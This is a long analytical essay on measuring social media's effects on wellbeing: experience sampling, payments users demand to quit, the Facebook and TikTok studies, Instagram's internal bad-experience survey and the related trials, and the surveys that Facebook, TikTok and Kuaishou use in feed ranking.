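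A platform already has exact logs of what each user saw, so it would only need to ask about mood. The difficulty is how much one person's mood varies for reasons that have nothing to do with a feed. Suppose a service wants to know whether it makes one particular user feel worse. If *p* is the share of her prompts that follow use, and *d* is the effect in SDs of her own mood, then an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

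answers needed = 7.8 / (*d*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))

The Twitter study's participants had *p* of about 0.27 and answered about 3.5 of their five prompts a day. At those rates:

| Effect on this user (SD) | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 0.3 | 440 | 4 months |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 3 years |

By then the user, the app and the feed would all have changed. Experience sampling is therefore a poor way to tailor a feed to one person's wellbeing, except perhaps for the few people with very strong reactions.

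Pooling answers across users makes it feasible to detect small effects on mood. If a type of post appeared before 1% of prompts and changed mood by 0.05 SD, about 317,000 answers would be enough to detect the effect, and a large platform could collect those in a day by asking each user once. But the platform would have to vary the posts at random, or it would mistake the sad songs people play after a break-up for a cause of sadness. It also couldn't tell which of the dozens of posts seen in half an hour affected the user's mood. Surveys about a single post avoid that problem. The simplest use is to assign users at random to one of two feeds, prompt each user once, and compare the two groups' answers.

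Missed prompts would bias the results. The Twitter study paid participants up to $25 for a week of answers, yet 30% of its prompts went unanswered, and few platforms would pay at all. Suppose users are upset 20% of the time, and answer 50% of prompts when upset but 80% otherwise. Only 14% of the answers would then come from upset users. A new feed that made upset users more likely to ignore prompts would appear to improve users' moods.

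Prompts can also change what they measure, an effect called reactivity. A text about Twitter makes people pick up their phones, and repeated questions about mood may make them dwell on it. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* reports no significant change in phone use after a week of three prompts a day. But fewer than 100 people supplied data for that check, and the results were compatible with a change of 27 minutes a day. The check covered only phone use, so the prompts could still have affected mood.

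A more basic problem is that users can later regret a half hour they enjoyed. Watching videos at one in the morning may be fun at the time but leave a user tired and irritable at work. The Twitter study sent no prompts after 10 pm, so it would have missed the fun, and a model that links mood to the past 30 minutes would not connect the bad morning to the videos. A recommender trained on responses to prompts sent straight after use would instead account for the fun but not the later tiredness and irritability. Sending some prompts the next morning would help, but by then it would be harder to separate the effect of one session from everything else that had happened.

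If the recommender could predict when a prompt was coming, it could also learn to save the funniest videos for the ten minutes before. The platform could prevent this by choosing the times at random and hiding them from the ranking system. It would still have to decide what to ask. Twitter use was associated with lower wellbeing and a stronger sense of belonging in the same half hours, so ranking a feed by wellbeing could produce quite different results from ranking it by belonging.

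## What users would pay to stay or leave

Anyone who ranks a feed by mood instead of belonging has decided for users which matters more. Economists prefer to let users decide. They ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a service, known as their willingness to accept. Each person decides how to weigh benefits such as amusement and invitations against harms such as envy and lost sleep. The sum of these payments over all users is the consumer surplus, the standard estimate of what a free service is worth to its users.

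### Getting an honest price

A user who is only asked to name a figure has reason to bluff, so researchers use the answer to help decide whether she is paid to leave. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $80 to someone. She states her lowest price, and then a computer reveals an offer drawn without regard to her answer. If the offer is above her price, she gets the full offer and has to leave. Otherwise she stays and gets nothing. She does best by stating her true price of $80. If she claims to need $120 and the offer is $100, she misses a $20 gain. If she says $50 and the offer is $60, she gives up something worth $80 for $60.

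The 2018 Facebook trial used this method. When the sample was weighted to resemble American Facebook users, the median price for four weeks without Facebook was $100 and the mean was $180, even with answers capped at $1,000. Multiplying the mean by 172 million users gives a consumer surplus of $31 billion over four weeks.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether a month off Facebook changed how much people would need to be paid to stay off for a second month. They asked before the first month and again at the end of it. Among people who had left, the amount fell by $14 to $18, or about 14%, relative to the control group. A month after the trial, these people also reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, however, the reduction was only 8% and could have been due to chance.

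The stated prices were somewhat unreliable. When participants learned that they would get $102 for the first month, they asked for much more for the second month than they had just asked for the first. Two months away may be more than twice as hard as one, but their comments suggested that they had also anchored on the $102. If the anchor's influence faded over the month, the true fall in their price was less than 14%. The researchers suggest that either Facebook is worth billions to its users even after a "detox", or stated prices are a poor basis for such estimates.

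*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would want $99 to stop. That ratio of about 20 is unusually large. People usually ask only about twice as much to give up a mug as they would pay to buy one. Sunstein suggests that some users regard social media as a "wasting time good", something they choose to use but don't think is worth buying. Others may have been protesting the idea of a fee for something that had always been free.

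The high figure looks no more trustworthy than the low one. For eight of the nine platforms in the survey, the median price users asked to leave was $99 or $100. Pinterest users are unlikely to value a month of access as much as WhatsApp users do, so many people probably just gave a round number.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

All these questions assume that everybody else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students what they would want if their fellow students left too. The main sample had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, surveyed in the summer of 2023. Each student first gave a price for leaving the platform by themselves for four weeks, then a price for leaving if the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to leave for money too. Finally, they chose between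 everyone leaving, themselves included, and everyone staying.

A student could "pay" for everyone to leave by turning down money. If she preferred everyone leaving to everyone staying, she then chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying with, say, $40 for her. One randomly chosen student would decide for the whole university, and the researchers would pay the others the amounts they had asked for, so she didn't need to worry about leaving them worse off financially.

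| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment demanded to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment demanded when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for users to leave | 83% | 56% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

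(Sunstein quotes $59 and $28 for TikTok, which come from a 2023 draft.)

Take an invented student, Maya, who gives the average TikTok user's answers. Set the value of a campus without TikTok at $0. She would pay $24 to get there, so her life with TikTok, along with everyone else's use of it, is worth −$24. She would also need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it must be $55 worse than that:

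value of being the only one off TikTok = −$24 − $55 = −$79

Maya is $24 worse off than she would be if TikTok didn't exist, but she stays because leaving alone would make her even worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can happen without addiction or any mistake on her part. An economist who asked only the first question would record a benefit of $55 and miss the trap.

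In the second row of the table, Maya would still want $39 to leave TikTok if the other students left too, so she would rather be one of the few on it than be off it with everyone else. An agreement to quit would therefore tend to break down unless something held people to it. The researchers suggest that students may enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends, or may like the videos but not the social side.

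It is less clear how far to trust the $24. The general exit would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, which never happened, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of the exit going ahead at 45%, so they may have taken the question fairly seriously. Only the last question allowed negative values, which could exaggerate the gap. But even if everyone who would leave alone for nothing is assigned a value of −$210, the average price for leaving TikTok alone is still $38.

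The sample is a bigger limitation, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps better. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% would still prefer a world without it. The averages also hide a difference between the apps. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user would have to be paid $10. Far more TikTok users would pay for a month-long break across campus than want the app gone for good, since a month off with friends is easier to like. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a separate experiment on a proposed US ban. People valued other social apps much more if everyone left TikTok than if only they did, so some students may have pictured their friends moving to another app together.

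A comparison with map apps makes the basic finding more credible. Students also valued map apps less in the collective question, which suggests that some of the drop has nothing to do with social media, but the value stayed well above zero. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% would prefer a world without map apps.

Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out when explaining why they still used it. That fear may not fully explain their use, since about a third of these users said they wouldn't much mind being the only one to leave.

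### Time people would rather not spend

A third of the TikTok users who wished it didn't exist mentioned addiction, which would distort the price a user puts on the app even if nobody else used it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review their 2020 experiment on addiction with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' Android phones logged their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

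To measure habit, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. To measure self-control, they let others set daily limits that took effect the next day. In this group, 89% used the tool, which people happy with their choices in the moment would not need, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

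Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model in which temptation makes people use apps more than they would have chosen in advance, and using them today increases use tomorrow. They estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps an average of 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The reduction would be under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% had said they didn't want to change their phone use.

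The estimate comes from a study in which researchers walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and a tool left in a settings menu would have had less effect. The study also took place during the pandemic and before short videos took over most feeds, so the figure for today's apps could be higher.

Overuse causes a small monetary loss, estimated at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $6 over four, because the minutes people would rather cut are the ones that matter least to them. The trap is much larger, since Maya's two answers differ by $79. The comparison is rough because the samples and apps differ, but it suggests that other people's use raises the price of leaving far more than weak self-control does.

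The time limits users set for themselves could be a useful signal. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more time from features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise watch time, but a platform could tell them apart in an A/B test by counting how many users set limits under each version, as long as it didn't hide the setting.

### Money against mood

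Sunstein takes this evidence to mean that many users would be better off if the platforms didn't exist, and that they know it. He is puzzled that people who had felt better during a month off Facebook still wanted about $86 to stay off for another. (That figure seems to be the original $100 less 14%, though the trial reports a change in averages, not a new median.) These users may have anchored on their first answer, failed to connect their better mood with leaving, or not wanted to be off Facebook while others were still on it.

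His last suggestion is the one a defender of payments would make. People may accept a little more anxiety in exchange for things that matter to them but that mood scales don't measure, such as political news or contact with relatives. On this view, the user knows what Facebook is worth to her, and a researcher who overrules her with a mood score is relying on a less complete measure. The 2018 trial gives this view some support, since a month without Facebook changed the price only modestly.

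The two measures disagree sharply in the same trial. Leaving Facebook raised people's happiness by about as much as the difference associated with an extra $30,000 in annual income, yet the median user wanted only $100 to leave for four weeks. Few people would treat $30,000 as the yearly loss from using Facebook, because income and happiness are only weakly related and, as a defender of the payment measure would point out, people want raises for many reasons besides mood.

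The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study asked for $55 to leave by themselves, but they also offered $24 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A defender who treats the students as the best judges of their own interests in the first case must do the same in the second. The argument that users are trapped therefore rests on their own choices and doesn't depend on mood scales.

Payments have one advantage over clicks as a signal, because someone who overstates her price may lose a good offer. In practice this risk is small, since researchers usually carry out only a small share of the choices people make. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), researchers promised to do so for one respondent in 100. Payments also give more weight to people with money, since $50 means less to a rich user than to a poor one.

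The more serious weakness, which deactivation trials share, is that a company can change the result by making it worse to leave. Suppose TikTok made being the only one off it worth −$100 to Maya instead of −$79. If her life on TikTok stayed at −$24, she would want $76 to leave instead of $55, and the estimated consumer surplus would rise by $21. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out people without an iPhone.

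### Paid subscriptions

Subscriptions record real spending, but they don't show how much nonsubscribers value a service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers and 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Most of the other 17 can use a free version, and Sunstein's respondents would pay only $5 for services they wanted $99 to give up.

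A subscription also shows only that the service seemed worth at least its price. A user who gets $21 of value from a $20 plan and one who gets $500 look the same in billing records until the price rises. In a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 69 paying ChatGPT users said what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools altogether. These answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay the higher price. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a stricter method, in which people bid for a week's subscription after talking to each of four AI models and could end up having to buy one. This compares models before people have grown used to them, but it can't show whether later conversations will help.

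Charging a flat fee for an AI companion has an advantage over advertising, because the maker earns nothing extra from an extra hour of conversation. But the maker still profits from whatever stops people from cancelling. Fear of missing out should matter less than on TikTok, since few users have friends who expect to meet them in a companion app, but attachment could take its place. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year would lose that shared history by cancelling, and the maker can make leaving harder by preventing users from taking the history elsewhere.

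To help separate habit from benefit, the maker could borrow the 2018 design and pay a random group of subscribers to stay away for a month. It could then compare how many resume at full price with how many keep subscribing in a group that never paused. If far fewer resume, the revenue depended on habit. If the rates are similar, habit is a less likely explanation, but some subscribers may be returning only to avoid losing their history.

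## Instagram's surveys of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's wellbeing team asked a random sample of users which of 22 bad experiences on the app had happened to them in the past seven days. The team called the project the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Accounts of the sample size range from almost 240,000 to about 269,000. The survey is more specific than the price a user puts on Instagram, which covers all the app's good and bad effects on her and so doesn't show whether the company should work on bullying or on crashes.

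### Five questions out of 22

Meta's slides on the survey (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, give the wording of the questions. Some are about serious harm, for example "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Others are about crashes, too many ads, or too few people seeing a user's posts.

Each person got five of the questions, chosen at random, and could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Only the first answer counted towards the published rates. The middle option came from an older Meta survey known as TRIPS. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who helped devise BEEF as a consultant, gave the TRIPS guide to the US Senate, along with other papers. According to the guide, reproduced in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023), the option reduces over-reporting because people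 who had a bad experience a month ago can report it without saying it happened in the last 7 days.

Users who reported recent bad experiences then answered questions about one of them, including where it happened, who was responsible, how they felt and for how long. The others got unrelated questions.

The team also surveyed a holdout group, users from whom Instagram had withheld the safety and wellbeing changes it made in the first half of 2021. They wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point between this group and everyone else. If 20% of users have a given experience, that takes about

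15.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² ≈ 25,000 answers per group

and because each person saw only 5 of the 22 questions, about 110,000 people per group. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report disturbing images or trouble posting, and more likely to report worries about data privacy. Few internal wellbeing efforts have had a test this good, and it suggests that half a year of work had changed only a few of the experiences on the list.

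### What the survey found

In the week before the survey, 51.6% of respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. In an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Béjar described this as half of users having "a bad or harmful experience", which is too strong, since seeing too many ads was enough to qualify. But the figure also leaves out the 17 experiences each person wasn't asked about. If the experiences were independent, asking everyone about all 22 would have given about 96%. The true share would be lower, because the same people tend to have several, but the total still depends heavily on the length of the list, so the rates for single experiences are more informative.

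Those need care too. Béjar's email quoted figures for 13- to 15-year-olds that he later said were unadjusted, because they left out teenagers who had reported no bad experiences at all. The slides give the share of that age group with at least one experience as 54.1%, and multiplying by it yields approximate rates for everyone that age:

| Past seven days, ages 13 to 15 | In the email | Of all users that age |
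|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | about 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | about 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | about 12% |

The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* also gives 13% for unwanted advances. The slides' gender breakdown is consistent with the other two rates. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves, and 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been bullied. Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) adds that 19% of this age group reported unwanted nudity and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. The age figures cover only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey, because age was the last question.

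### Reports, rule violations and answers

Instagram already counted bad experiences in two other ways, both of which made them look much rarer. The first was user reports. In the email, Béjar estimated that 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience in a week, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would see the content removed. Some of the gap is harmless, because people don't expect moderators to deal with bad experiences such as crashes. Much of the rest is behaviour that upsets people without breaking a rule. Béjar gave the example of his 16-year-old daughter, who was told to get back to the kitchen when she posted about cars.

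The second was prevalence, the share of content views that show something against the rules. Béjar suspected that prevalence was low because the rules covered so little of what hurt people. He had some evidence, since Facebook research using 2018 data had found that users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules. But the gap also arises partly because prevalence counts views, while the surveys count users. Suppose prevalence is 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, and a user sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bad posts are spread evenly, she has a 39% chance of seeing at least one that week, even if she and Meta agree about every post.

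A statistic based on views of posts is also a poor measure of what happens in private. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said they happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger.

Meta could lower prevalence by loosening a rule, and lower the number of reports by making the report button harder to find. The best argument for surveying users is that neither change would lower the survey rates.

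### What a count of events leaves out

People can more easily say whether they received an unwanted advance last week than how happy they have been. They don't have to rate anything on a scale, so the dispute over wellbeing scales doesn't apply. Their answers also show the company a problem it could fix.

The answers still depend partly on users' judgement. Meta didn't define "unwanted sexual advances", and the violence question covers only images that "bothered" the user. A school lesson on harassment could raise the reported rate of unwanted advances even if nothing changed on Instagram. The question about feeling worse because of other people's posts is harder to answer because it asks users to identify the cause of their own mood, which economists have struggled to do even in studies with thousands of participants.

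A count is also a poor measure of how much each event matters. When Meta's researchers multiplied each experience's rate by how often it happened, seeing too many ads ranked first. Impersonation ranked last, although people who had been impersonated took more action in response than anyone else. Weighting experiences by how much they discourage posting would be no better, because unwanted advances were among the least likely to do so and would rank near the bottom.

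The survey missed people who had already left Instagram because of bad experiences, and it did not record good ones. The slides also don't compare the answers with a wellbeing scale, so we can't tell from them how much happier users would be if the rates halved. A later internal Meta study, described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*, came a little closer to linking answers with content. Teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw significantly more posts that focused on or judged bodies, or related to disordered eating. The posts could make teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already feel bad could seek out such posts, and a ranking system that learns from behaviour would tend to strengthen the link in either case.

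### Project Daisy

Instagram had also tested a product change aimed at one of these experiences, feeling worse by comparison with others. In Project Daisy, people could see how many likes their own posts received but not how many other people's did. Instagram and Facebook both ran trials, Facebook's only in Australia. Internal documents give these changes, with margins of error:

| | Instagram | Facebook |
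|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |

Overall engagement on Instagram also fell, but likes mattered less to users, and some described good effects on themselves and others. Teenagers on Facebook worried less about being judged. Older Facebook users cared no less about getting likes, but worried slightly less about who could see the count. Users of both services disliked that it was harder to tell which posts were popular.

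All of the reported benefits concern likes, or users' own opinion of the change. None is a measure of mood, life satisfaction or symptoms. Users could also see that the counts had gone and could guess why, so a demand effect is likely. Daisy probably made likes less important, which was the intention, but whether it made anyone happier is unclear. The business results were much more precise, at least on Instagram. (Facebook's margin for revenue was so wide that it could have hidden a loss twice the size of Instagram's.)

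The researchers recommended launching on Instagram, partly because of praise from policymakers, journalists and academics. They conceded that their findings didn't strongly support a launch and that the decision was "a judgment call". They advised against launching on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people", though that average mostly reflected adults because teenagers made up only about 5% of users. The Instagram launch was planned for March 2020 but happened in May 2021, as a setting that users had to turn on themselves.

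### How the research came out, and what the trials heard

Meta published neither study. The Daisy documents were among those Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, and Béjar took the survey results to the Senate and the press in 2023.

Meta first defended itself in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), which said that its researchers look for problems to fix, "which is why the worst possible results are highlighted in the internal slides". In notes added to some of the leaked slides, Facebook pointed out that the participants were not a random sample, so the results didn't apply to teenagers on Instagram generally. Both points are fair for the small studies they address, but the second doesn't apply to BEEF, which surveyed a random sample of users, though many of them didn't finish the survey.

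In a 2025 deposition that Rozen quotes, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" and said the company does not generally share their results. Meta's researchers had designed the survey to compare the holdout group with other users. People do misremember and exaggerate, but such errors matter much less in that comparison.

The survey came up in a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 about a young woman's claim that she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes messages shown in court. In them, a Meta researcher wrote that BEEF had included a question about emotional impact, but "for policy/legal reasons, I was told we need to delete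 the data". The researcher added that staff could no longer ask about emotions in surveys. Mosseri testified that the researcher was "mistaken" and that Meta still had BEEF data. He also said he had never read the whole survey.

Both statements could be true, since Meta might have kept most of the data and deleted the answers about emotions. The court exhibit lists the follow-up questions and has slides with headings that give results for all of them except which emotions people felt and how long those emotions lasted. This fits the researcher's account, but it is weak evidence because the analysis was still in progress when the slides were made.

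Meta and Google lost that case, and the plaintiff was awarded $6 million. A larger trial, in a case brought by four states, opened in Oakland that August. Béjar told the jury about the internal surveys and said the company nearly always chose growth over safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyers replied that the company had taken the risks to teenagers seriously and had not deceived anyone about them. On cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his own teams had not solved any of the problems.

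George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified that he had been told the team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports that the team wanted break reminders switched on by default for younger teenagers. Volichenko said they didn't get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Mosseri answered that Instagram launches many safety features and improves them over time. Meta made the reminders a default for teenagers after introducing separate teen accounts in 2024.

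The jury never weighed this evidence because Meta settled first. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to limit teenagers' daily and late-night use, without admitting wrongdoing. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

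### When the company owns the survey

Instagram didn't rank posts by BEEF, so creators and algorithms had little chance to game it. The wellbeing team had wanted regular measurement and formal goals for reducing bad experiences, but Béjar says leadership did not adopt all of this. The remaining risk was that the company could make harm appear lower without changing the app.

A company could drop the most damaging questions, or reword them so that results can't be compared from year to year. It could also keep counting events but stop asking people how the events felt, as the researcher described. Without those answers, an unwanted advance and an unwanted advertisement each count as one bad experience, so the company could report real progress on the total by fixing crashes. Or it could end the research, as Meta did with Project Mercury. Béjar understood that about half of the Facebook research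 team doing similar work lost their jobs in 2023.

Even an honest company has a reason not to measure harm, because plaintiffs can use the results as evidence, and without those results the company can say that the harm is uncertain. The settlement makes harming teenagers more expensive, but it also gives every other platform's lawyers a reason to advise against asking teenagers whether they have been harmed.

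Outsiders can ask similar questions without a platform's permission, and no platform can cancel their surveys or delete the answers. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US civil rights group, runs such a survey every year. In its *Online Hate and Harassment* (2022), 58% of people from marginalized groups reported hate-based harassment in the past 12 months, the same share as in 2021. ADL also added a separate survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in 2022. But 12 months is a long time to remember, and an outside pollster can't see what respondents were shown or withhold a new feature from a random group of them. A regulator could combine an outsider's independence with a platform's access by setting the questions and publishing the answers, while requiring the platform to supply a random sample of users and a holdout group.

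## Surveys built into ranking at Facebook, YouTube and Pinterest

Instagram used its survey of bad experiences to compare groups of users, not to choose which posts to show. Several platforms also run item-level surveys, which ask about a single post or video, and use the answers in ranking. (Ratings of a chatbot's replies work similarly.) A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what people see, so it trains a model to predict how they would answer about the rest.

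Very few people respond to these surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows a survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 200 videos a day would answer about once every seven weeks at most.

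### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform first decides when to show a survey. Kuaishou waits until a user has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it gets no survey answers about videos people skip right away.

It then corrects for who answers. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large Google recommender and found that satisfied users were more likely to respond. Their remedy, inverse propensity weighting, estimates each person's probability of answering and counts each answer as one divided by that probability. Here is an invented example:

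| | Surveys shown | Answers | "Satisfied" | Weight per answer | Weighted "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 1,000 | 80 | 72 | 12.5 | 900 |
| Casual users | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 600 |

Of the 100 answers, 84% are "satisfied". After weighting, the figure is 75% (1,500 out of 2,000), because casual users now count as much as keen ones.

The weights correct only for differences the platform can observe, such as how often someone has answered before. If satisfied casual users were twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, the true share of satisfied casual users would be about 43%, not 60%, but the weighted figure would still be 75%.

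TikTok uses the same correction, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. Given one video a user disliked and one the user didn't, their model predicted a higher chance of dislike for the disliked video 74% of the time without the correction and 77% with it. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, the correction raised this from 71% to 86%. But they could only check it on people who did respond, so the result is weak evidence about people who never do.

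Platforms then predict how everyone else would answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers. That accounts for only 4% of the variation, but it can still help a recommender choose among many videos. If the recommender picks the top 1% by predicted answer, and the relationship holds at the extremes, those videos will average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on actual answers.

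Finally, the platform adds the predictions to the ranking formula:

score = engagement terms + (weight × probability of a given survey answer) + …

An answer such as "I don't like it" would get a negative weight. After TikTok launched its survey model, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. One upgrade to the model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

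### What platforms knew in 2024

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organized, five of the seven platforms said they used item-level surveys. Several had found at least one question whose predicted answers correlated with long-term retention. Other questions had failed, and results depended on the wording and on how a platform defined retention. The organizers knew of no clear public evidence that using such surveys in ranking helped retention.

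According to leaked results, a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 found that ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" survey question cut views of misinformation by 12%. The leaked results also cover a signal that is easier to collect, clicks on the small X that removes a post. Using predictions of those clicks in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%.

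Companies have since published the results of several tests. In a seven-day test at Kuaishou, time spent watching rose by about half a percent in each of two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5% respectively, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Company staff wrote all of these papers and have little reason to publish a test in which a survey made users happier but led them to use the app less.

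### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them. The inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions and newer measures of user behaviour, content and interests.

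Meta compared the new model with the rule it had previously used to infer interests. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches, which gives the following approximate counts:

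| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly called matches | 191 | 151 |

The old rule was a weak baseline, since predicting "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was. The survey model is more accurate than either, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong.

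Meta uses the model's score to give likely matches a modest boost and to demote unlikely ones. It also uses the score earlier, to find candidate videos. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. If 39% of videos matched people's interests before, a relative rise of 5.4% would bring the share to about 41%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. Its post also omits the length of the tests and their margins of error.

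Higher ratings are good evidence that the model works as intended, since Meta trained it to predict answers to that question. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because a video can match someone's interests and still harm them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. That person could truthfully answer that the videos match their interests "a great deal".

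### Asking people whether they will return

Other Meta researchers wanted a question that would predict retention. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to come back to the platform for "more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They ran separate surveys asking whether a video matched people's interests and whether it was worth their time. Unlike Kuaishou, they asked about skipped videos too.

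They then tested whether each answer helped predict if someone would watch videos the next day. The comparison model already used data on the past 28 days of activity, that day's activity, the content and the user's demographics.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
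| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, which is not very surprising, since people answering it are predicting the outcome. Someone who opens the app every evening may say she is likely to return regardless of which video she has just seen.

To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a user would say she was likely to return. They adjusted each video's score as follows:

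- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, *a*
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract *b* × (0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

With invented values of *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, a video with *p* = 0.80 gains 0.05 points, one with *p* = 0.50 keeps its score, and one with *p* = 0.18 loses 0.10. The researchers set the lower threshold so that, excluding neutral answers, about 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. About 40% of demotions would therefore be mistakes.

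A 14-day A/B test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The rise in sessions is tiny and only just distinguishable from zero. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about once more a year. The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are larger and probably matter more to users.

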